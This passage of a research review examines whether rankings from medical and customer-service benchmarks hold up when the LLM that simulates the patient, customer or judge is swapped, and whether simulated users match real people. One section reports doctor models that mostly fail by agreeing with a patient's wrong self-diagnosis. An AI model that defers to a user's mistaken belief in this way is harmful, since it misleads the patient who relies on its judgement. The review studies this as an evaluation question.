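The average effects of the doctor agent and the patient simulator don't fully account for the scores in the swap table. For example, Sonnet 5 as the doctor agent averages 7.4 points below the overall mean of 23.9%, and GPT-5.4 as the patient raises the average by 1.9 points. Together, these effects predict a score of 18.4% for the pair. The actual score was 24%, and the 5.6-point difference reflects the combined effect of luck and any interaction between the agent and the simulator. Across the whole table, these differences have a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

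That is no more than chance should produce, given noise of 4.6 to 5 points per run, so the table provides no evidence that particular pairings of agent and patient matter. The correlations support the same conclusion. With noise of 4.6 points and agents that differ as much as these do, two runs with the same patient should have a correlation of about 0.7, which is almost exactly the median correlation when the patient was swapped.

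This doesn't show that the interaction is zero. The noise estimates are rough, and an interaction of 2 or 3 points per pairing could easily go undetected. That would be enough to decide first place, since the averages of the top four are within a point of each other. Fang and colleagues state in their discussion that the choice of patient and judge has limited effects on rankings. For the patient, a more accurate conclusion would be that any effect was too small for this test to detect.

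Some of the noise may also not be due to chance. In the step-limit experiment, Grok 4.7 passed 22% of tasks at the default limit, 50% with 45 steps, 38% with 60 and 30% with no limit. It's hard to see why 45 steps would help so much more than unlimited steps. Perhaps a technical problem affected some of the runs, or a service changed between them. If so, an agent's score could change after a patient swap for reasons unrelated to the patient or the tasks.

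### Was the default patient harder?

The agents' mean score is lowest, at 19.3%, when GPT-5.4-mini simulates the patient. With the other ten patient models, the mean ranges from 22.8% to 25.9% and averages 24.4%. Each mean over eight agents has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a gap of 5 points looks like a real score shift, possibly because a small model may give vaguer answers.

The second default run, in which GPT-5.4-mini again played the patient, makes this doubtful. Its five agents average 24.8%, close to the 25.0% that the same five average with the ten replacement patients in the patient swap. With the default patient in that swap, they average 20.4%. This low mean may therefore be due to that one run and not to the model. If Fang and colleagues ran the default patient first and the replacements later, anything they changed in between would look like an effect of the patient.

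An unusual default run would also make the rankings seem less stable than they are, because every rho in the table compares a patient's ranking with the one from that run. The rankings can instead be compared with the results on all 333 tasks, where GPT-5.4-mini is also the patient but Opus 5 comes first among the eight agents and GPT-6 Astra third. This ranking has a correlation of 0.71 with the one from the GPT-5.4 patient, up from 0.36 with the default run. Its correlation with the ranking from the GPT-6 Astra patient is 0.99, although that patient was tested on only 50 of the tasks. The median over the ten replacement patients barely changes, at 0.74, so using the larger run as the reference mainly raises the lowest correlation.

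The ten replacement patients are about equally difficult. Their means differ by no more than chance would produce, even though the models simulating them range from Claude Haiku 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

### Does an agent do better with a patient from its own family?

KlinikeBench is well suited to testing the self-preference hypothesis because it has agents and patients from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok families, and in 23 of the 88 pairings the agent and patient come from the same family.

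The average score in these 23 pairings is almost exactly what the agents' and patients' averages predict. The standard error of the difference is about 1 point, so a general family advantage of more than 2 points is unlikely.

In four pairings, the same model plays both roles:

| Model | Score with itself as patient | Average with the other ten patients |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 17.0% |
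| GPT-6 Astra | 28% | 30.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 18% | 16.4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 34% | 29.4% |

Two models scored higher when the same model played the patient, and two scored lower. Gemini 3.8 Flash had one of its lowest scores with itself as the patient, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. Grok 4.7 provides the strongest evidence for a family effect, scoring 34% with each of the two Grok patients, but it scored 36% with GPT-5.5 as the patient.

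Outside medicine, *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models manage another person's emotions, did find self-bias. Each of its two simulators gave a higher score to its own model. Unlike the simulated patient in KlinikeBench, these simulators also seem to do the scoring, so this may be the familiar bias of LLM judges.

### Changing the judge instead

Fang and colleagues also changed the judge, the model that decides whether the agent asked about each must-ask topic. They had other models rescore the conversations with the default patient and left the other three conditions for a pass unchanged.

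| Judge | Mean pass rate | Largest change for one agent, in points | Rho with original scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, repeated | 19.3% | 4 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 6 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 15.3% | 10 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.5 | 17.5% | 6 | 0.95 |

The rankings change less when the judge is swapped than when the patient simulator is. GPT-6 Astra ranks first or ties for first with every judge except Gemini 3.5 Flash. With Gemini, the strictest judge overall, Astra's score drops from 30% to 20% and Opus 5.5 ranks first.

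These results don't show that the patient matters more than the judge, because the two tests aren't comparable. A new judge scores the same conversations, so an agent that had a lucky run still benefits from it, but a new patient requires new conversations, which adds new random variation to every agent's score. The estimates above suggest that this variation alone could lower rho to about 0.7.

The judge test also includes a repeat with nothing changed, which the patient test lacks. The repeat gives a rho of 0.99, so the values of 0.88 for GPT-5.4 and Gemini probably reflect real differences between judges. But even at temperature 0, the repeat changed the pass rates of five of the eight agents by 2 to 4 points.

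### The two tests with more doctor agents

Hou and colleagues built ClinicalMC from hospital stays and case reports to score models on steps from choosing a department to making the final diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini originally played both the patient and the examiner, who reports test results. The researchers then replaced it in both roles with Qwen3-Next-80B, and then with DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat. They report that the rankings of the tested models remained "largely consistent".

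On the 1,275 Chinese cases, the 22 doctor models' average scores with GPT-4o-mini as the patient correlate with their average scores with Qwen3-Next at a rho of 0.70. When the patient model changes, the doctor model Qwen2.5-72B rises from 13th place to first, and its final diagnosis score rises from 32% to 68%. This effect is surprisingly large, since the patient only has to present recorded facts. In the benchmark's main setting, the doctor model also receives the correct answers to earlier steps, so it depends little on what the patient says.

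With DeepSeek as the patient, Qwen2.5-72B again scores 68% for the final diagnosis, and its overall average is within 0.2 points of the result with Qwen3-Next. Only the original run differs, as may also be true in KlinikeBench, so something other than the patient probably changed after it. In the English results with the DeepSeek patient, 7 of the 21 models have exactly the same figure for the final diagnosis as for treatment planning, which looks like a copying error. It lowers their averages by several points and makes that ranking unreliable. Despite its size, ClinicalMC is therefore weak evidence for or against the results holding when the patient model changes.

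*ClinDEF*, which is more informative, tested 15 doctor agents on the same cases with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each playing both patient and examiner. The agents' ranking by diagnostic accuracy was almost the same with all three simulators, with a rho of 0.95 to 0.96 for each pair. Seven agents had the same rank with all three, and the top four never changed.

These results are convincing without a rerun because luck in the new conversations tends to lower the agreement between rankings. Sharing the same cases could raise it, since an agent that happens to suit them benefits with every simulated patient. A wide spread between strong and weak agents would also raise it, and the 15 agents here probably have a wider spread than the eight in KlinikeBench. Still, the stable top four is the best evidence so far that the leaders on a medical benchmark can stay the same when the simulator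 model changes, at least when all the simulators are strong models.

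## What do swap tests of simulated users outside medicine add?

Tests of customer service and office agents work much like tests of diagnostic agents. An LLM (the user model) plays the user, the agent under test talks to it, and a program or a judge scores the result. Some of these tests include more agents than most medical ones, and some repeat every run, which the medical swap tests rarely did. They suggest that changing the user model can move an agent's score by 5 to 10 points. Strong agents seem to stay ahead of weak ones, but the order among the best is unreliable. One study found that a simulated user can favour an agent without seeming any less realistic.

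### How a customer differs from a patient

Several of these studies use τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, or its successor τ²-bench. The simulated customer gets written instructions, for example to return one item and exchange another. The agent looks up the orders, follows the shop's rules and changes the shop's database. In τ-bench, the agent passes if the final database matches the expected one and its replies contain the required information. A program checks both, so the result doesn't depend on an LLM judge.

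The choice of simulator model should matter more in medicine than in tests with simulated customers, because a patient model has to decide more often what is relevant and how to fill a gap. A customer's instructions spell out what they want, while a patient knows that something is wrong but not which facts matter. In the earlier example of the blood clot, nothing on the case sheet marks the flight from Singapore as the decisive detail.

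On the other hand, a simulated customer has more control over the task than a simulated patient, who mostly answers questions. The customer decides what to ask for next, whether to accept an alternative and when to stop, and a careless "yes" can lead the agent to change the wrong order. Since these differences work in opposite directions, the size of an effect in customer-service tests is a poor guide to its size in diagnostic tests. The pattern, such as which agents change places in the ranking, is more likely to carry over.

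### One agent with four customers

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks three times with each of four user models.

| User model | Average success | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

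The gap between the two Claude models is 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.8. Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though this is the largest of six differences and three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. By comparison, the AgentClinic swap changed a doctor agent's score by at most 6 points.

It isn't clear why Sonnet 4.5 made the test easier. Seshadri and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the model's greater ability from that of contamination, as its training data may have included the benchmark's tasks. A simulated customer whose model was trained on the solution could steer the agent towards it. The same could happen in medicine, because AgentClinic and SDBench take their cases from exam questions and published articles. A patient model trained on a case might fill the gaps with details that fit the answer.

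The researchers also suggest that results may vary less when the agent and the user run on similar models, because the GPT-4o customer had the smallest spread. Three runs per model are too few to support this suggestion.

They then had people play the customer. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria talked to the GPT-4o agent about 18 of the tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels. A task's level was the share of five earlier runs with a GPT-4o customer in which the agent had completed it (0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%). The agent's average success rate on the 18 tasks was therefore 50% with the simulated customer, and it was 45.2% with the US participants.

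These averages are close, but the errors within groups of tasks were larger and went in opposite directions. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed with the simulated customer, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had completed 60% of the time with the simulated customer.

Some of this would have happened anyway, because a task that fails five times out of five may just have failed by chance and will tend to do better in later runs with any customer. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, the expected later rate is 14% after no successes in five runs and 57% after three. The results with people are far from both figures, so the customers' behaviour probably mattered too, although each level had only three tasks.

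The simulated customer also represented some people better than others. The agent completed 50.6% of tasks for US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Averaged over the difficulty levels, the simulation was off by 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second.

Seshadri and colleagues advise researchers to report results with several user models. Doing so would have revealed the 9-point difference here, but swapping user models with only one agent can't show whether the ranking of agents would change.

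### A user with a fixed list of answers

The simulated user has much less freedom in *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark has 516 tasks in simulated everyday apps, such as shopping and email. To complete them properly, the agent has to ask the user something, such as which of two notes to attach to an email. The user model has a short list of questions and answers, and it checks whether the agent's question matches one of them. If so, it gives the listed answer in its own words. If not, it deflects, for instance by telling the agent to decide. Chen and colleagues checked 312 of these replies by hand and found four that were wrong.

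In this test, an agent running on GPT-5.5 completed 78.1% of the tasks when it had all the user's answers from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to give any. Swapping the model that simulates the user could therefore change the score a lot, unlike in ProMed's test on Chinese exam questions, where the patient's replies barely affected the score.

The GPT-5.5 agent scored 39.2% with GPT-4.1 as the simulated user, 41.8% with GPT-5.5, and 44.5% with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues call the simulator stable because the standard deviation of these scores is only 2.2 points. But the scores span 5.3 points, which is more than the GPT-5.5 agent's 2.9-point lead over the GLM 5.1 agent in the main results.

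Chance could account for much of that span. By Wang's rule of thumb, the difference between two runs of 516 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so 5.3 points is borderline significant for the largest of three differences. "Stable" is fair if it means that none of the three simulated users ruined the test. But the swap doesn't establish that GPT-5.5 would beat GLM 5.1 with another user, because only the GPT-5.5 agent was tested with different users.

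The agent got the middle of its three scores when its own model played the user, so there is no sign of a same-model advantage. But all three users were OpenAI models, and other model families were not tested. Swapping the user also changes part of the scoring, because the score depends on the user model's record of which listed questions the agent has asked.

### Twenty-five agents and two customers

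In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested far more agents. They ran 25, built from 13 models by six providers, on τ²-bench with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the customer. They repeated the test with GPT-5.4 as the customer and reported that the agents' order held, with a rho of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for the original.

Bodhwani and colleagues test whether an LLM judge that reads the conversations ranks agents in the same order as their actual success at the tasks. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the success ranking is 0.94 when Sonnet 4.5 plays the customer. The 0.93 appears to be the same correlation with GPT-5.4 as the customer, not the agreement between the two customers' rankings. Bodhwani and colleagues don't report how well the success rankings with the two customers correlate.

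In an invented example, agents A, B and C complete 70%, 60% and 50% of tasks with simulated customer X, and 50%, 60% and 70% with simulated customer Y. If the judge ranks the agents by success with each customer, the correlation between its ranking and success is 1 both times, even though changing the customer reversed the agents' order.

For the same reason, the result can't rule out a family advantage, although Bodhwani and colleagues conclude that it does. If Claude agents did better with a customer simulated by Claude, their success and the judge's scores would probably both rise, and the two rankings would still agree.

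A complete reversal is very unlikely in the real data. With the Sonnet customer, success ranged from 28% to 87%, so the effect of changing the simulator would have to differ enormously between agents to bring the weakest level with the strongest. The order of strong, middling and weak agents therefore probably held. But this evidence is indirect, and the second run used 114 tasks per agent, the size of the retail set, while the first also included airline tasks.

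Among the top 11 agents, the correlation between the judge's ratings and success was only 0.51 with the GPT-5.4 customer. With the Sonnet customer, it ranged from 0.25 to 0.51 depending on which of four LLMs was the judge. Nine of these agents were within 13 points of one another, and each score had a standard error of about 3 points. Even a rerun with the same customer would therefore probably have changed their order.

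The main judge's mistakes were also concentrated among closely matched agents. It preferred the worse agent in 31% of pairs whose success rates were less than 10 points apart, compared with under 1% of pairs with wider gaps. These figures are for judges, not simulated customers, but any disturbance will reorder agents with similar scores before it reorders agents whose scores are far apart. KlinikeBench had a similar pattern.

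*GAUGE* includes two direct comparisons of simulated customers, both with Sonnet 4.5 as the only agent model. The agent ran in twelve configurations, four of them deliberately weakened, for example by cutting its replies short. When GPT-5.4 replaced Sonnet 4.5 as the customer, average success fell from 32% to 21% on the same tasks. The drop is probably too large to be due to chance, but it could mean either that GPT-5.4 is a harder customer for any agent or that Sonnet 4.5 does better with a customer simulated by the same model.

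The other comparison changed the customer's design by replacing the default persona with six others, including an impatient, an anxious and a terse customer. Average success fell from 47% to 27%, but the twelve configurations kept roughly the same order (rho = 0.83). This rho compares rankings from different simulated users, but the four crippled configurations inflate it. If they stayed at the bottom and the other eight were ordered randomly, rho would still average about 0.7. As in *MedRoundsQA* and *ProMed*, the simulated user's design seems to have mattered more than its model.

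### Assistants that need the user's permission

*Proactive Agent Research Environment* (Nathani, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the simulated user a different kind of influence. An assistant watches what the user does on a phone and offers to help, for example by scheduling a meeting after an email arrives, but it can act only if the user accepts. The user model is instructed to reject vague offers. A model that applies this instruction loosely would let more plans through, which should help careless assistants most.

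Nathani and colleagues had GPT-5-mini simulate the user while seven assistants attempted 143 tasks four times each. The simulated user accepted 78% of the offers from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 18% of those from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They report that the assistants' rankings held when other models simulated the user.

That is encouraging, but much of this ranking is easy to preserve because the four large models completed 35% to 42% of the tasks and the three small ones 3% to 19%. First place is effectively a tie, with Gemini 3 Flash at 42.1% and Claude at 42.0%, each with a standard error of about 1 point. Claude leads by 18.2% to 16.1% if a task counts only when all four attempts succeed. The order of these two with another simulated user would therefore be weak evidence of which is better.

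### A user with a favourite

These swaps test whatever differences happen to exist between models. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately created a bias and checked whether existing methods for evaluating simulators would detect it.

They started with real sessions in which people worked with an agent on something like an app or a design. An LLM wrote a profile of each person, covering their goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping, and a simulated user then played that person with a new agent. In one of ten deliberate distortions, they instructed the simulated user to favour a particular agent by excusing its errors, accepting imperfect work and giving warmer feedback. The user's goal, requirements and writing style stayed the same, and the other agents got the ordinary simulated user.

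In this study, a judge labels each message, and an agent's score rises when the user accepts the work or ends the session and falls when the user corrects or rejects something. A user that favours an agent therefore raises its score directly.

Zhou and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with one based on real users' reactions. Favouritism lowered the agreement (Kendall's tau) by 0.04 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.08). The study's main comparison of simulators used nine agents. With that many, switching one pair changes tau by 0.056, so the average loss is less than one switched pair. The researchers describe the changes in the favoured agents' scores and ranks as substantial, but they give no figures for individual agents. Those changes could be substantial even though the average loss in tau is small, because tau averages over all pairs and rises if the bias happens to move an agent towards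 its correct place.

Four existing evaluation suites failed to detect the favouritism. SimulatorArena mainly checks whether the simulated user writes and interacts like a person. VISTA checks whether the user is consistent with its profile, knowledge and goal, and SWE-Together checks whether it covers the original person's requests. Sim2Real compares patterns of behaviour across many conversations. A simulated user that favours one agent can do well on all four because it has the right goal and sounds natural. Detecting the favouritism requires comparing how the user treats different agents.

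The biased conversations got higher combined scores from SimulatorArena and SWE-Together, partly because their simulated users showed less frustration. A detector meant to spot simulated users flagged the biased ones less often. The biased set also usually scored better on one of Zhou and colleagues' own measures, which compares the mix of requests, complaints and other messages with that of real users. People who tried to pick out the biased conversation from a pair were right only 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

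SimulatorArena came close to detecting the favouritism. It includes a rating of the agents, and the agreement between the resulting ranking and the reference fell by 0.03, but the interval for that change included zero. The one measure that did detect the favouritism also compared agents with each other.

Even that comparison detects bias reliably only when the bias is strong. When all the favoured agent's conversations were biased, agreement with the reference ranking separated biased from unbiased sets almost perfectly, scoring 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. When a tenth of the conversations were biased, the score was only 0.55. A model's accidental preference is probably closer to the weaker case.

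### Could a simulated patient have a favourite?

Most diagnostic tests score the diagnosis, not the patient's satisfaction, so a simulated patient could help one doctor agent only by giving it more or better facts. This might happen without any instruction, for example if the patient model replies more fully to long, friendly messages or to questions worded like its case sheet.

A benchmark that also let the simulated patient rate the consultation would be more exposed to a change of simulator model. Satisfaction can be a very poor guide to success. In *GAUGE*, three people rated 150 customer service conversations, and the agent had failed the task in 57.5% of those they found satisfactory, almost the same as its failure rate across all 150 (57.3%).

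The usual checks on simulated patients would probably miss this sort of favouritism. The clinicians in KlinikeBench rated how human the patient seemed, and *MedRoundsQA* tested whether the patient's answers matched the record. A simulated patient could do well on both checks and still volunteer the decisive symptom more often to one doctor agent than to another.

The most realistic simulator does not necessarily give the most accurate ranking either. Zhou and colleagues also compared six simulators with no deliberate bias on the same nine agents. The one running on Claude Sonnet 5 behaved most like real users overall, but it put 10 of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order compared with the ranking from real users (tau = 0.44). SimulatorArena's simulator, running on the smaller GPT-5-mini, behaved less like real users but got only 6 pairs wrong.

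## If simulated patients agree with one another, do they agree with real people?

A doctor agent may score about the same with different simulator models but quite differently with real people, because the models can share the same habits. In a large UK study, people who consulted an LLM about a medical scenario did much worse than simulated people who consulted the same LLMs. In a customer service study with 31 simulator models, the agent appeared to perform better with most of the general-purpose models than with people. Neither study included enough agents to show whether a ranking of agents made with simulated users would hold with real ones.

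### Reliability and validity

A test is reliable if it gives the same result when something that shouldn't matter changes, such as the model that plays the patient. It is valid if it measures what people want to know, which here is how well a doctor agent questions and diagnoses real patients. A patient swap tests reliability. In this invented example, the test is perfectly reliable and still picks the wrong agent:

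| Doctor agent | Simulated patient X | Simulated patient Y | Real patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 66 | 45 |
| B | 60 | 56 | 52 |
| C | 50 | 46 | 35 |

Agent A starts with one broad question and asks little else. Both simulated patients answer it in full, so A does well with both. Real patients leave out half of the story, and agent B gets more of it from them by asking specific follow-up questions. The two simulated patients produce the same ranking of agents (rho = 1), but B is the best agent for real patients.

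Adding more simulator models wouldn't reveal this error. A's advantage is the same with every simulated patient, so the equation that splits a score into its parts counts it as part of the agent effect. Suppose the agents' scores, averaged over many simulator models, have a variance of 100, and 30 of that comes from how well each agent suits the habits that all the models share. If the other 70 reflects real ability and the two parts are independent, the correlation between the agents' scores and their real ability can't exceed √(70/100), or about 0.84, however many models the test uses.

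Simulated patients built on different LLMs are likely to share habits, because LLMs learn from much the same text and their developers train them to be helpful. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten LLMs from five companies with people who acted as patients in 21 recorded consultations about breathing problems. All ten models kept closer to the clinician's wording than the people did. On one measure of how similar an answer is to the question before it, people scored 0.60 and the models scored 0.67 to 0.73. All ten models also used fewer fillers and hesitations than the people, so swapping one of these models for another would not have exposed either habit.

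### 1,298 people and their simulated replacements

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested real and simulated people on the same task. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

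The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them up to two scenarios to handle as if they were at home. Three groups could consult an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). People in a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites. Each participant chose a level of care and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list.

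In the simulated version, GPT-4o played every participant. It was instructed that it had no medical knowledge, should use lay language and must not invent symptoms. It read a scenario, consulted one of the same three LLMs and answered the same two questions. Ten runs of each combination of scenario and LLM produced 300 conversations.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
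|---|---|---|
| The LLMs alone, given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants with an LLM | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People with an LLM | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used an LLM were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care and were worse at naming conditions. The simulated participants chose the right level about as often as the LLMs did alone, so the simulation reproduced almost none of the difficulty that people had with that choice.

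The transcripts show that people lost information at two points, when describing the scenario to the LLM and when choosing among its suggestions. The LLMs mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the participant never supplied the rest. The LLMs suggested about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions on participants' final lists were correct only slightly more often, at 39%.

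Only the first of these losses applies to most diagnostic benchmarks, where the doctor agent names the disease and the patient doesn't have to choose anything. The gap between 60.7% and 34.5% therefore probably overstates the error in such a benchmark. It would be fairer to compare how often the LLMs mentioned a relevant condition to people and to simulated participants, but the article gives this figure only for people.

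Bean and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict which scenarios people would find hard. Their measure was a regression coefficient, which would be 1 if a scenario that was 10 points easier for simulated participants was also 10 points easier for people, and 0 if there was no relationship. For choosing the level of care, the coefficients were 0.33 with GPT-4o as the assistant, 0.31 with Llama 3 and 0.20 with Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

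The first set of coefficients may understate how well the simulation separated easy scenarios from hard ones. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and assistant, the simulated participants chose the right level of care either every time or never. Suppose people had scored 60% on every scenario that the simulated participants always got right, and 30% on every scenario they always got wrong. The coefficient would be only 0.3, even though the simulation had separated the scenarios perfectly. This doesn't explain the results for naming conditions, where the coefficients are about zero. But each of those coefficients is based on ten scenarios, and the margins of error, from 0.29 to 0.51, are wide enough that a modest relationship is possible.

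The all-or-nothing results are a problem in themselves, because people given the same scenario say different things. Ten runs of one simulated participant are more like one person's answer repeated ten times than like answers from ten people.

The study can't validate or refute a ranking, because it included only three assistants and their order depends on what is counted. Command R+ came last at naming conditions on its own. In conversations with people, it mentioned a relevant condition most often (73%), yet its users named the fewest. Some of these differences could easily be due to chance.

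The study has other limits. The participants were acting out a scenario, without the worry or symptoms of a real illness. The researchers collected the human data between August and October 2024, so all of the models are now old, and newer assistants may be better at drawing information out of people. GPT-4o was the only simulator model, so the study doesn't show whether other models would have made the same mistakes.

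### Thirty-one simulated customers

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested many more simulator models, though in customer service. They had 451 people in the United States play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task. They then ran the same tasks with 31 LLMs as the customer. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

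The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and more with most of the general-purpose simulator models, up to 77.8%. It did worse than with people when the simulator was one of four models trained specifically to imitate users or human conversation. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the four models' trouble following complicated instructions rather than to greater realism.

The transcripts suggest why the agent had an easier time with GPT-4o than with people. Messages of three words or fewer made up 29% of people's turns and 1% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% of people's. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. The person playing the customer answers a request for a name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273", can't identify the order and needs eight turns. GPT-4o writes full sentences, confirms the order number and the refund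 method together, and finishes in three turns. Simulated counselling clients also tend to cooperate and improve quickly, which raises the counsellor's score, according to *PSI-Bench* (2026), a study of simulated patients with depression.

More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except among OpenAI's GPT models. Prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration made it less polite and less forthcoming at the start, as people are. But it also moved the agent's success rates further from those with people. With tasks grouped by difficulty, the average error rose from 18 points to 29. This trial used only 50 tasks and one prompt.

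The researchers warn that the size of these effects may not carry over to medicine. Rankings of agents may not carry over either. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 LLMs with simulated users in six domains. MiniMax M3 came first in health consultations and last in customer service, while Gemini 3.8 came first in customer service and 18th in health. The health score counts how many of the expected questions the model asked, which is quite different from completing an order. Still, knowing which agents cope with real customers would be little help in predicting which ones cope with real patients.

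Zhou and colleagues propose using simulated users to compare agents broadly, then having people do a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, to see whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. Simulation is fast and repeatable, and running every agent on every task with people would cost too much. They think agreement among several simulators makes it less likely that a result depends on one model or prompt, but that a claim about real users still needs a check with people. Their own study couldn't check a ranking this way because people talked to only one agent.

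### Starting from real patients' conversations

A simulated patient could also be built from records of how real patients write. Matos, Buege and colleagues (2026), in *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*, analysed 2,053 real conversations between patients and a health chatbot. Because people varied widely in how they communicated and expressed emotion, the team's simulator models clinical facts, emotional state, conversational strategy and writing style separately. Most of the team works at Verily Health, which has its own health assistant, and this may explain their access to this kind of data.

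Fifteen people tried to tell the simulated conversations from real ones and were right 55% of the time, little better than guessing. The researchers then used five patient personas and 1,164 cases graded by clinicians to test how well four LLMs judge urgency. The patient's communication style could significantly change the result.

This is a better foundation than a prompt that tells a model to be a patient. But it doesn't show that an LLM would judge a real patient and that patient's simulated counterpart to be equally urgent, because the graders compared how the conversations read, and the comparison of the four LLMs used simulated patients. To show this, the researchers would need to compare the LLMs' accuracy in the real conversations with their accuracy in simulated versions of the same cases.

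### How much does the patient's behaviour matter?

In most of the medical tests that swapped the simulator model, the doctor agent's accuracy changed by only a few points, but changing how the simulated patient behaves can lower it far more.

*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight doctor models on 300 cases, first with a clear and accurate patient and then with a "noisy" one. Each noisy patient had two of six kinds of noise, which include poor memory, limited health literacy, anxiety and reluctance to disclose, at mild to fairly severe levels. A patient with a memory problem might say that the pain began "maybe last week" when the record says three days ago. A second step checks each of the patient's replies against the record and has the model rewrite any that contain an invented fact.

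Every doctor model lost accuracy. The drop ranged from 15.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B to 24.5 for Mistral-7B and averaged 19. A single kind of noise lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Mansouri and colleagues also replaced the patient's model, Llama 3.1 70B, with Qwen2.5-72B. The rate of invented facts went from 6.7% to 7.1% and the realism rating from 4.05 to 4.08 out of 5. This shows that the two models played the patient about equally well, but they didn't report diagnostic accuracy for this swap, so we don't know whether the doctor models would have scored the same.

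Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, tested one kind of patient behaviour, certainty about a wrong diagnosis. They used 1,273 four-option licensing-exam questions and had GPT-4o-mini play the patient. The biased patient believes a plausible wrong option, stresses the facts that support it and plays down the rest, but doesn't leave any out. After three rounds of conversation, the doctor model picks an answer.

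| Doctor model | Ordinary patient | Biased patient | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | −7.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | −22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | −19.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.0% | 25.0% | −39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | −25.8 |

The doctor models mostly failed by agreeing with the patient. When GPT-3.5 was wrong, it chose the patient's preferred answer 81% of the time, compared with the third expected if its errors were random. The conversations usually contained the facts it needed. When o1-mini read GPT-3.5's conversations with the biased patients and gave the final answer, accuracy rose from 25.0% to 63.7%.

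These losses don't measure the gap between simulated and real patients. Mansouri and colleagues gave every noisy patient two communication problems, which is probably more than many real patients have. Zuo and colleagues deliberately made the bias strong and say this may exaggerate the effect on ordinary consultations. When Schmidgall and colleagues scripted milder biases in AgentClinic, GPT-4 lost only 4 points.

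If most simulator models play a cooperative and articulate patient by default, swapping one for another covers only a small part of the range in which real patients differ. In that case, if a swap changes the score by 2 points, that is no evidence that moving from simulated to real patients would change it by the same amount.

### Do the doctor agents keep their order?

Doctor models mostly keep their ranking when the patient's behaviour changes. In *VeriSim*, all seven ranked in the same order with clear and noisy patients, though this was partly luck, because two of them were less than a point apart both times. Noise hurt the weaker models more. The three small ones lost 23 points on average and the four large ones lost 16, while the gap between first and last place widened from 26.5 points to 35.7. This agent-by-simulator interaction made the existing order clearer.

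In Zuo and colleagues' study, 2 of the 15 pairs of models switch places between the ordinary and the biased patient (rho = 0.89). The switch between GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash means little, because the gaps are 1.5 points or less. The other switch looks real. GPT-3.5 leads Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B by 2.7 points with the ordinary patient and trails it by 10.5 with the biased one, and scores varied by less than a point over three repeated runs. GPT-3.5 seems unusually easy to persuade, which tests with only the ordinary patient would not show.

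Both sets of models range from weak to strong, so their ranking was fairly easy to preserve. Among closely matched top models, first place could depend on how easily each one gives in to a patient.

These comparisons are also between one simulated patient and another. None of the studies here ranked a large set of doctor agents with simulated patients and then again with real people. Bean and colleagues found that real people often give incomplete information at first. Simulated users tend to supply more. Tests with simulated patients therefore probably undervalue agents that are good at noticing what is missing and asking for it, though the size of this error is harder to guess.

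### Sounding human is weak evidence

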